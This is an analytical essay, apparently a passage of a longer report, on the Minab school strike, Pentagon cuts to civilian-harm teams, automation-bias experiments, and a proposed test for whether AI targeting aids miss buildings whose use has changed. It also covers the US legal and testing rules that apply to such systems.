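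Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the programme in 2025. He first asked the top commanders to choose between losing 65 per cent of the staff, keeping a small office in Washington and abolishing the programme. ProPublica reports that nine chose the first option, which preserved the most, and that the heads of the nuclear and cyber commands rejected all three and asked to keep everything. Centcom warned in a memo that scaling back would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". The warning carries weight because commanders themselves face any delay that extra reviews cause, but it was a prediction, and the memo's quoted passage gives no error rates with and without the teams.

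Reports differ on the size of the cuts. The Los Angeles Times reports a reduction of roughly 90 per cent across several teams, to fewer than 20 people, with Centcom's team cut from ten people to one. A Czech summary of Politico's reporting, on natoaktual.cz, gives a fall from about 200 to fewer than 40. Both imply a similar starting size but disagree about how many people stayed, perhaps because they count different offices. ProPublica puts Centcom's full team at 16, which may count posts rather than people. All of these accounts describe a programme that had lost most of its staff before the war in Iran.

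The Pentagon's central office shrank from 40 people to nine, according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*, which relays reporting by The Intercept. Remaining staff said they were not allowed to investigate incidents such as the Minab strike. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

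According to the Czech account, the Pentagon replied that it was reviewing the structure of these offices and would build their functions into the combat commands. That could be a sensible reform, since a specialist in the planning room hears of a target sooner than one in Washington. But Centcom, itself a combat command, had one such specialist left. A defence official also claimed that Maven gives civilians a "better layer of protection". That is hard to accept for February 2026, because some Centcom personnel had expected Maven to flag stale information before it was able to. In August ProPublica reported that the Pentagon might partly revive the programme.

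#### Would a full team have caught the error at Minab?

No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the school before the strike. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that this was because of the staff cuts and a decision to leave the group out of planning and operations. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year. They may well be right, but such a programme could still miss a particular school.

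A full team could have prevented the strike only if it had picked the site for review. Ten people spending an hour on each of 1,000 targets would need 12.5 working days, so in the last week of February they would have had to choose which targets to review. A compound in a provincial town, labelled as a naval facility, does not look like an obvious candidate.

The team would then have had to recognise the school. A specialist who began with a public map of Minab would probably have found it, but one who took the target as given and mapped the civilians around it could have made the same mistake as the analyst who estimates collateral damage. Finally, the commanders would have had to listen to the team, and they had reportedly already bypassed alerts about old intelligence.

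Suppose the team reviewed half of the opening targets, recognised eight in ten of the mislabelled schools it examined, and persuaded commanders to act on eight in ten of those. The chance of saving any one mislabelled school would be 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 32 per cent. These figures are invented, and nobody has published real ones. With one specialist kept away from planning, the actual share of targets reviewed was close to zero.

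### Claims about people and claims about buildings

The Kabul strike began with a mistake about a person and the Minab strike with a mistake about a building, and reviewers need different evidence to catch each kind. They need evidence such as intercepted calls or informants' reports to check whether a man belongs to an armed group, and his location can change within the hour. They can check a building's function against images and public listings, and that function usually stays the same for months or years.

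The Israeli military used two AI systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to generate targeting recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants. According to early reports, operators had only seconds to decide on a strike that Lavender suggested. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of automation bias among American cadets, argues that this account is probably wrong. Based on later reporting by the Washington Post, it argues that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

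If so, the commanders who set the rules bear more responsibility than the operators, but the reviews may still not have been thorough. If commanders accept names that are 90 per cent likely to be right, about 100 names on a list of 1,000 will be wrong. A reviewer who only confirms that each name passed the threshold will remove none of them. Even a perfect check of the names would not show what kind of building each man was in or who else was there.

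Estimates of how many people are inside a building can also become wrong overnight when people are displaced. A planner who estimates occupancy from a pre-war register will count residents who have fled and miss families who have moved in. Schools are especially prone to this error, because in wartime a school without pupils often becomes a shelter.

On 10 August 2024 an Israeli strike hit the al-Tabaeen school in Gaza City, where roughly 6,000 displaced people were living. It came at about 4.40 a.m. on a Saturday in the summer holidays, when anyone relying on a school timetable would have expected the building to be empty. Palestinian health authorities reported at least 80 deaths.

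Israel had recognised the school, however. Its military said it knew that the building was a shelter, and that Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad were using it as a headquarters. It named 31 people killed in the strike whom it described as militants, said its steps to limit harm included using precise munitions, and called the reported death toll inflated. The Euro-Mediterranean Human Rights Monitor disputed the first 19 names. It reported that three were people killed before the strike and three were elderly civilians with no military ties, and it found no evidence of military use of the school.

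The planners already knew that al-Tabaeen was a school, so a school detector or a search of public maps would have added nothing. A reviewer would have needed evidence for the claim about the militants and a current count of the people sheltering there. The dispute over the strike is therefore of little use for understanding outdated building records, but it does show why a reviewer has to check more than whether the building is labelled correctly.

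### Experiments with wrong advice

Psychologists study automation bias by giving people a task along with advice from a machine, some of it deliberately wrong. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest such study with a military theme, conducted on 9,000 adults in nine countries.

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly hidden. In most of these rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in training.

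People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate estimated from the researchers' statistical model was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. More skilled participants also switched less often after AI advice. Those who had got every practice round right switched about 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got none right.

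Switching is not necessarily an error, since partly trained observers may do well to take good advice. Kahn and colleagues distinguished switching from error when they repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier sample of similar age who had also attended university.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Based on the counts, these shares appear to cover all trials with AI advice, including those where the AI was right. A model restricted to trials where the AI was wrong predicted rates of 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was.

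Training may explain the gap, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but they could not prove it. The cadets were volunteers, took the test three years after the public did, and scored much higher on the practice task (77 per cent correct, against 52 for the public). The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, so skill is a less likely explanation.

For Minab, the main limitation of the cadet experiment is that it tested only errors of commission, in which a reviewer follows a wrong recommendation. It did not test errors of omission, in which a reviewer does nothing because the system raised no alert. A reviewer who passes an old entry because no warning appeared makes an error of omission, as do staff who wait for Maven to flag it. An experiment closer to the problem would give officers a stack of target folders, a few of them with outdated labels and no alert, and count how many of the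 outdated ones they stopped.

#### Why the error rates differ so much

In other experiments people deferred to the AI far more often. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed participants eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to remember the symbol, heard a robot give an opinion that was in fact random, and decided whether to fire a missile.

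When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time in the first experiment (135 people) and 67.3 per cent in the second (423 people). When it disagreed, their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second. Participants were somewhat less willing to reverse a judgement that the target was civilian.

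Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real target identification, and their percentages cannot be compared directly with those for the cadets. But the cadets could still compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory to check. A reviewer who sees the entry "naval facility" and has no current picture is closer to Holbrook's participants. Access to evidence may protect against bad advice at least as well as a sceptical character does.

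Experience reduces reviewers' dependence on AI but does not stop wrong advice from misleading them. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their estimates overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases wrong advice overturned a correct judgement. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger, because the experts relied more on the AI, but it did not make these reversals more frequent. More experienced experts depended on the AI less.

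How much work it takes to disagree also affects what reviewers catch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check AI-suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. Those who had to enter a correction when they rejected a figure accepted more wrong suggestions than those who did not. People sceptical of AI caught more errors, and bonus payments for accuracy had no consistent effect. An officer who can approve a target with one click but must write a page to reject it is likely to approve more wrong targets, and telling the officer to be careful may not help much.

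People may not notice how far they rely on a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants questioned a robot adviser's moral understanding, and none described following it blindly. Such self-reports are weak evidence of behaviour, as the reversals in Holbrook's experiments suggest, although resolving a moral dilemma is a different task from identifying an image. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is held accountable, so no single percentage from these studies can be used as the error rate of a targeting cell.

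Reviewers can also cause deaths by trusting a system too little. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Reviewers taught to distrust every machine would also learn to dismiss a correct warning that a target is a school.

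### When new evidence seems to agree

Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, can occur without a computer. In both the Kunduz and Belgrade strikes, people received a warning and interpreted it to fit what they believed. American investigators found that the Kunduz gunship crew favoured a description that matched the building already on its screen over coordinates that pointed elsewhere. Before the Belgrade bombing, staff in Naples took an analyst's doubts to mean that the building was a different but still legitimate target.

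These two cases were chosen because they ended badly, so they cannot show how often the bias occurs. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) suggests how an AI might strengthen it. In its experiment, teams answered quiz questions with two AI systems that could agree or disagree. The teams missed 3.9 per cent of their chances to benefit from correct AI advice overall, but 64.5 per cent when one AI confirmed their wrong answer. Similarly, Holbrook and colleagues found that participants became about 16 per cent more confident when a robot agreed with them at random.

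The same risk applies in a targeting cell, although the work there is very different from a quiz. If software repeats a database entry that an analyst has already read, the analyst may feel more certain without having learned anything new.

### What makes a review independent

A second reviewer needs evidence that could contradict the record, because a review is not independent if both people read the same record and answer the same question. The minimum is a current image and, for schools that look like barracks from above, one other source that did not come from the target database.

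The order in which the reviewer sees the evidence may also matter. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they receive an AI's advice, or giving the advice only on request. Earlier researchers had reduced overtrust this way in a task about planning healthy meals. In targeting, the reviewer would look at the image, write down what the building appears to be, and only then open the record. Nobody has shown that this works for targeting, but it would take little extra effort.

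The wording of a question affects what evidence a reviewer looks for. A reviewer who is asked "Is this a naval facility?" will look for features of a naval facility, such as walls and large buildings, which a school may also have. Asking "What would show this is civilian?" directs the reviewer to features that distinguish a school from a naval facility.

Suppose that one in 100 sites recorded as bases is now a school. If walls appear at 90 per cent of bases and 80 per cent of schools, seeing a wall barely changes the probability that a site is a school. If painted play markings appear at 2 per cent of bases and 60 per cent of schools, they are 30 times as likely at a school. Seeing them raises the odds that the site is a school from 1:99 to 30:99, a probability of about 23 per cent. A base is still more likely, but no commander should attack on those odds without finding out more.

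A reviewer who doubts a target must have the power to hold the strike, which the analyst who doubted the Belgrade target lacked. Devitt (2022) argues that people can be morally to blame for a decision only if they understood the situation, could intervene and had real control over the choice. An officer who signs off a target without current information or the power to stop the attack meets none of these conditions, and blaming that officer afterwards would let the people who designed the process avoid blame.

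The power to stop a strike has two drawbacks. A reviewer may hold a lawful target until it moves, and a cautious reviewer may hold dozens of lawful targets. The first risk is small for fixed sites such as the Minab compound, because buildings don't move. A temporary hold that a named senior officer can lift only by answering the reviewer's objection in writing would limit the second. It would also make rejecting a target about as easy as approving it, which Beck's results support.

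#### The hours needed

The table shows how much time independent review of 1,000 targets would take, assuming eight-hour working days. The opening attack on Iran was roughly that size.

| Time per target | Total work | One reviewer | Ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 16 hours 40 minutes | Just over 2 days | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| One hour | 1,000 hours | 125 days | 12.5 days |

A reviewer with one minute can read the label, glance at a picture and check for an alert. That may be enough for an isolated missile battery in a recent image, but it leaves no time to search in Persian for a school or to ask why a wall has appeared. A reviewer with an hour can do both, and can also call the analyst responsible for the record.

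If a command left 1,000 hour-long reviews until the last 48 hours, it would need about 63 people working two eight-hour shifts each. Centcom had one civilian-harm specialist. In peacetime, one person could do the reviews in about half a year, and an analyst would then need to recheck only the sites where something had changed.

Commanders who have too few reviewers can also shorten the target list. With ten reviewers and two eight-hour days, a command has 160 hours, enough to spend an hour on each of 160 targets. It could strike those first and hold the other fixed sites until somebody had checked them. The delay is a military disadvantage because the enemy will use it to move people and equipment out of the remaining buildings, but it also gives reviewers time to find out whether any of those buildings is a school.

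## A worked test for outdated data

Nobody has published a figure for how often targeting software, or the people using it, would miss a school that used to be a barracks, but a test could produce one. The test below is for a hypothetical system that takes a location, reads its target record, examines a satellite image and flags the site if it may be protected. The system's results and error rates are invented for illustration.

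### Choosing the sites

The testers need sites whose use changed on a known date. For example, Fort Ord, a US Army post in California, closed in 1994, and a state university opened on part of it the next year. The testers should take the date from a document such as a school register or hospital licence. If they took it from the target database, any error there would also be in the answer key.

A set made up only of converted schools would reward a system that flagged everything, so the testers also need other kinds of site.

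| Site | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Became protected | A barracks that is now a school | Misses |
| Changed but still military | A barracks with a new wall and a sports pitch | Whether any visible change causes a flag |
| Lost its protection | A closed school that an army now uses as a headquarters | Whether an old civilian label causes a false alarm |
| Unchanged | A barracks in use throughout | Ordinary false alarms |

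Engineers must keep all these sites, and their close neighbours, out of the training data. The testers should also leave in the test any schools that nobody can recognise from above, although the researchers who mapped African schools removed such schools from their own data.

### Varying the three ages separately

The testers run each site through the system 12 times, once for each combination of image, classifier and record (2 × 2 × 3). One image is from before the change and the other is from after it. The two versions of the classifier are trained on equal numbers of pictures, but one training set ends ten years earlier than the other. The record is correct, outdated or blank.

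The test needs a blank record because a correct one would identify the site as a school. The system could then flag the site without using the image, which would hide any weakness in the image or the model.

Suppose the test includes 100 former barracks that are now schools, and the system misses this many:

| Model and image | Correct record | Blank record | Outdated record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent model, current image | 0 | 20 | 35 |
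| Old model, current image | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| Recent model, old image | 0 | 96 | 99 |
| Old model, old image | 0 | 96 | 99 |

An outdated model or image causes extra misses only when the record is blank or wrong, because a correct record compensates for either. A tester who started with everything current and made only the model or only the image outdated would therefore find no extra misses, and might wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

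With a recent model and a current image, the outdated record causes 15 more misses than a blank one. In those cases the system recognised the school from the picture, but the old entry changed its answer. Engineers could fix that by changing how the system combines its sources, without collecting any new pictures. The 20 schools missed with a blank record probably still look like barracks, and finding them would require another source, such as a school register.

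The testers should report misses separately by site type, region and years since the change. If the system misses 7 of 350 converted sites in Europe and 10 of 50 in West Africa, the overall miss rate is about 4 per cent, but the rate in West Africa is 20 per cent.

The time since the change can affect the result in either direction. A school that opened last month may have no playground and no entry on public maps. One that opened ten years ago has had time to get both, but the military's record of it may be very old.

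### Letting the system answer "unknown"

The system should be able to return "unknown" when the image is too old, when it looks unlike the training images, or when the sources conflict. If the record is blank and the only image predates the change, "unknown" is the right output.

To give that answer, the system needs the date the satellite took the picture. The testers should therefore include some images with a wrong date, such as the day somebody copied the file. A system that relies on the wrong date will treat an outdated image as current.

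Suppose the system flags 84 of 100 converted sites, answers "unknown" for 12 and passes 4. There are 4 misses if staff hold every "unknown" target until they have resolved it correctly, and 16 if they treat "unknown" as permission to continue. The testers should publish both numbers. They should also publish the share of unchanged sites marked "unknown", because a system that gave that answer every time would have no misses by the first count but would leave staff to check every site.

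### What the rates mean for 1,000 targets

Suppose a command has 1,000 proposed targets, and five have become protected since analysts last checked the records on them. The system catches 90 per cent of such sites and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest.

- It can expect to catch 5 × 0.90 = 4.5 of the five.
- It can expect 995 × 0.05, or about 50, false alarms.
- The chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.90⁵, or 41 per cent, if the misses are independent.

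Only about one flag in 12 is correct, so a reviewer may dismiss many in a row before reaching a school. If each flag takes one reviewer an hour, ten reviewers could still check all 54 or so within a day, compared with 12.5 days for the whole list.

The misses may not be independent. If all five sites are schools of the same design, the system may recognise all of them or none. The chance of at least one miss then falls to 10 per cent, but if the system misses one school, it misses all five. The expected number of misses is 0.5 in either case.

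The system would have to catch about 99 per cent of converted sites to bring the chance of any miss below 5 per cent, since 1 − 0.99⁵ is 4.9 per cent. A 1 per cent miss rate is therefore a reasonable goal for a list of this kind.

The number of converted sites depends on the age of the records. If 1 per cent of sites change use each year, the chance that a seven-year-old record is wrong is 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 6.8 per cent. In a list of 1,000 such records, about 68 would be wrong. If all 68 had become protected sites, a system that caught 90 per cent of them would miss about seven, and its chance of missing none would be less than one in 1,000. At the same rate of change, a list with only five converted sites in 1,000 would be about six months old.

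The calculation assumes a steady rate of change. Real conversions may come in bursts, as when an army closes many bases at once, and even a two-year-old record can then be unreliable.

### How many converted sites a test needs

If a system's true miss rate is 1 per cent, the chance that it misses none of n converted sites is 0.99ⁿ. That chance drops below 5 per cent at 299 sites. A test of about 300 converted sites with no misses therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the miss rate is below 1 per cent. A smaller test with no misses can rule out only higher miss rates at the same confidence.

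| Converted sites tested, with no misses | Miss rate is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the system misses one site, the testers need 473 sites to support the same claim. They should set the number in advance, because testers who keep adding sites until the result looks good will eventually pass a poor system.

Many good systems would fail the 299-site test. A system with a true miss rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, would complete the test without a miss only 22 per cent of the time. A larger test that allowed a few misses would be fairer to the developer, but it would need more converted sites.

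Separate results for each group would require even more sites. Two site types, four regions and three ranges of years since the change make 24 groups. At 299 sites per group, the test would need 7,176 converted sites, which no military is likely to find. At 30 per group, it would need 720. That could support the 1 per cent claim for the sites as a whole, but for any single group with no misses, it could support only the claim that the miss rate is below about 10 per cent.

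The sites also have to be reasonably independent of each other. If one education ministry converted 300 barracks into schools and painted the same yellow lines in every yard, a detector might pass the test by recognising the lines. Passing would then be weak evidence that the detector could recognise schools in another country.

### Two checks on the same site

A command might combine two checks that each miss 10 per cent of converted sites. The second check helps less if it misses many of the same sites as the first.

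| Overlap between the misses | Chance that both miss a site | Chance that at least one of five sites gets past both |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond coincidence | 1% | 4.9% |
| Half of each check's misses have a shared cause | 5.3% | 24% |
| Complete | 10% | 41% |

Two checks could miss exactly the same sites if both rely on the same old record, as when a language model summarises the target folder and a reviewer reads the summary. If the testers measured each check alone, they would find a miss rate of 10 per cent for both and might multiply the two to get a combined rate of 1 per cent, when the actual rate could be 10 per cent. They need to run both checks on the same sites and count the sites that both miss.

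The second check also adds work. If the two checks produce false alarms independently and staff examine every site that either check flags, the expected number of false alarms rises from about 50 to 97.

### Monitoring after deployment

A system can pass the test and then get worse in use, because buildings change and engineers update the software. A drift alarm flags signs that the incoming data no longer resemble the test data. Suppose the system labelled 6 per cent of sites "unknown" in the test and now processes 1,000 sites a week. Chance would rarely push the weekly share above about 8.3 per cent, which is three standard deviations above the test rate. If the share reaches 11 per cent, somebody should find out whether the cause is snow, a new satellite or an unfamiliar region.

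That alarm would not detect a school that had moved into an unaltered barracks. It would also not detect that a database was ageing, because the entries stay the same while the buildings change. The command should therefore also track the age of its records and the share that are past their review date.

Planted test cases can reveal such errors. Staff create a target folder for a known school, label it a barracks and see whether the software and the reviewers catch the error. They must do this in a copy of the system with no connection to live target lists, because a test folder that reached a live list could get the school attacked. If staff plant five cases a week, a system that misses 20 per cent of them will still catch all five in about one week in three. Sixty cases without a miss, which would take 12 weeks, would be good evidence that the miss rate is below 5 per cent.

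Audits of rejected targets give evidence from real work. An auditor reviews proposals that staff rejected because a site proved to be protected, and checks who or what found the error and whether anyone corrected the database. The most useful cases are those the software passed and a person then rejected, because each one confirms that the software missed a protected site.

The same audit can help estimate how many errors nobody found. Suppose the software identified 18 protected sites on a list, and reviewers who had not seen its flags identified 15, of which 12 were the same. The reviewers found 12 of the software's 18, or two thirds. If they also found two thirds of all the protected sites, the list contained about 22.5. Together the two found 21, so one or two probably remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals and seeing how many turn up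 in a second catch. If the software and the reviewers relied on the same old records, the estimate will be too low.

Before anyone uses a retrained model, the testers should run it on the sealed set and compare its results with the old model's site by site. Suppose the old model missed 12 of 300 converted sites and the new one misses 9. The new model may have fixed nine of the old errors and introduced six new ones. If those six are all clinics in one country, the command there should keep the old version until engineers have corrected the problem.

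Repeated use also makes a test set less reliable. A model with a true miss rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing the 299-site test. If engineers submit 20 such models and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent. Testers need to add new sites regularly and limit the number of attempts.

### What the weapons rules require

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not define those terms or mention software. The more persuasive view is that software that influences which buildings an army attacks is part of its method of attacking, particularly where staff rarely reject a recommendation. A government could still argue that a program that only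 recommends targets is not a weapon, means or method of warfare.

A legal review is a good time to ask for a test like this, because lawyers cannot judge whether a system can distinguish schools from barracks without knowing how often it fails. But when a state adopts a system, reviewers cannot establish whether the records will still be accurate five years later, so they could make their approval conditional on monitoring.

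The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews the legality of its weapons under its own rules. How much review a system gets can depend on whether it counts as a weapon. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 asks for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and exempts non-weapons such as passive sensors from extensive review. The Pentagon issued a corrected version in November (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The memo covers only counter-drone systems. If the Pentagon applied a similar deadline to targeting software, lawyers would have time to read the results of a finished test, but ten days would be too short for anyone to assemble 300 converted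 sites.

#### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, last updated in January 2023. It requires realistic testing, data sources that the relevant personnel can audit, and monitoring to identify when a change in the system or its surroundings calls for new tests. Autonomous weapons that need senior approval must get it again if their algorithms, target sets or operating environments change substantially.

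All of this would suit a system that flags protected sites, but the directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". It would cover target-recognition software inside an armed drone, but probably not software that shows a planner a list of targets for someone else's missiles.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, described a continuing disagreement in July over what counts as an autonomous weapon. No new version was publicly known by early November.

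CSIS wants the update to treat the whole AI-enabled chain as a weapon system, including the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. This is the better approach for outdated data because the mistake at Minab was in the information about the target, not in the missiles.

The Pentagon's description of its own software suggests that the directive does not cover it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes an official as saying that the Pentagon's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", which would mean that targeting software remains an aid to human decisions. But the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. It would be much harder to argue that the directive does not cover those systems.

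NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the 2023 directive does not cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it. This slightly overstates the gap, because the directive requires AI in weapons to be robust and consistent with the department's ethical principles. The directive does, however, assign the guidance on AI testing to other offices.

#### The Pentagon's testing manual

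The testing rules cover more systems than the weapons directive does. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) defines an AI-enabled system to include any software, application or tool that uses AI, even in part. The manual therefore appears to cover decision-support software that the department buys through its acquisition system, whether or not that software is a weapon.

Much of the worked test has a counterpart in the manual.

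| Part of the worked test | What the manual requires |
|---|---|
| Sites that the developers have never seen | An independent test set that testers withhold from the developers |
| Pictures unlike the training pictures | New examples that reflect changing conditions |
| Software and reviewers tested together | Evaluation of the combined human-machine team |
| Drift alarms | Timely detection of data drift |
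| New sites added over time | An independent test set that grows |
| Retesting after retraining | A plan for regression tests and criteria for further testing |
| A return to the old model | Support for reverting to earlier versions |
| Old target records supplied on purpose | No specific requirement |

The last row would have mattered most at Minab. The manual requires a strategy to keep input data from harming the model's behaviour. A careful tester could take that to include old database entries, but another could meet the requirement by checking the images without checking how old the records are.

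The manual also excludes generative AI until testing methods mature, so it covers image classifiers but not language models that search Persian websites or summarise target folders. This is a serious gap, because a search of Persian websites was the check most likely to have exposed the error at Minab.

The Department of Defense's guidance for earlier stages of development is not binding in the same way. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can alter the output. It advises involving testers from the start and leaves fuller coverage of generative AI to later editions.

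#### Whether projects follow the guidance

GAO, the congressional auditor, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Officials from three of the projects did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, but monitoring is easier to build in before a system is finished. Ten projects are also too few to represent the rest.

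The office that promotes responsible AI across the Pentagon had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

Independent testing is also limited for weapons that the Pentagon buys through a fast-track process. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in February 2026 the independent test office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such programmes. In a separate review, GAO found that the department's testing policies did not fully follow leading practices such as testing in repeated rounds, which a system that depends on changing records needs.

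### Scarce sites and secret data

Developers could object that too few converted sites exist to run such a test. Former barracks that became schools on a documented date are uncommon, and those in Europe or California may look nothing like those in Iran.

Instead of a real conversion, testers can use any working school and label it "barracks" in a separate test copy of the database. This shows whether an outdated entry overrides a current picture, and 300 schools would be easy to find in most regions. The miss rate would probably be too low, though, because a purpose-built school looks more like a school than a converted barracks does. Testers should report this rate separately and use real conversions to judge how well the system recognises a changed building.

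The manual also allows synthetic data, such as an artificial image of a barracks with a playground added. Testing on such images can expose a gross failure with little effort. A good score is weak evidence, because whoever made the images decided which signs of a school to include.

If a region has too few sites for even a small test, the military should say that it has not tested the system there. The system could then answer "unknown" by default there, which would send every site to a reviewer. Commanders would dislike the delay, but it would give them a reason to pay for collecting the missing cases.

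The test set would have to stay secret, because governments will not release their sharpest images or their target records, and an enemy who had the set could learn how to make a barracks pass for a school. The developers shouldn't see the set anyway, so keeping it from them improves the test. But the public would have to trust a result from the organisation whose system was being tested.

A security-cleared body outside the command could hold the sites and run the test. It could publish the number of sites, misses and "unknown" answers for each broad region without naming any building. Before the test, it could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the set, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. An auditor with access could later use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had removed the difficult sites.

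Civilian researchers could run the same test on commercial images and public records. The result would show how much an old record or image affects an ordinary classifier, though it would not give the military system's miss rate. If the military then reported far fewer misses, outsiders could ask whether better images explained the difference or whether the military's test had left out schools that still look like barracks.
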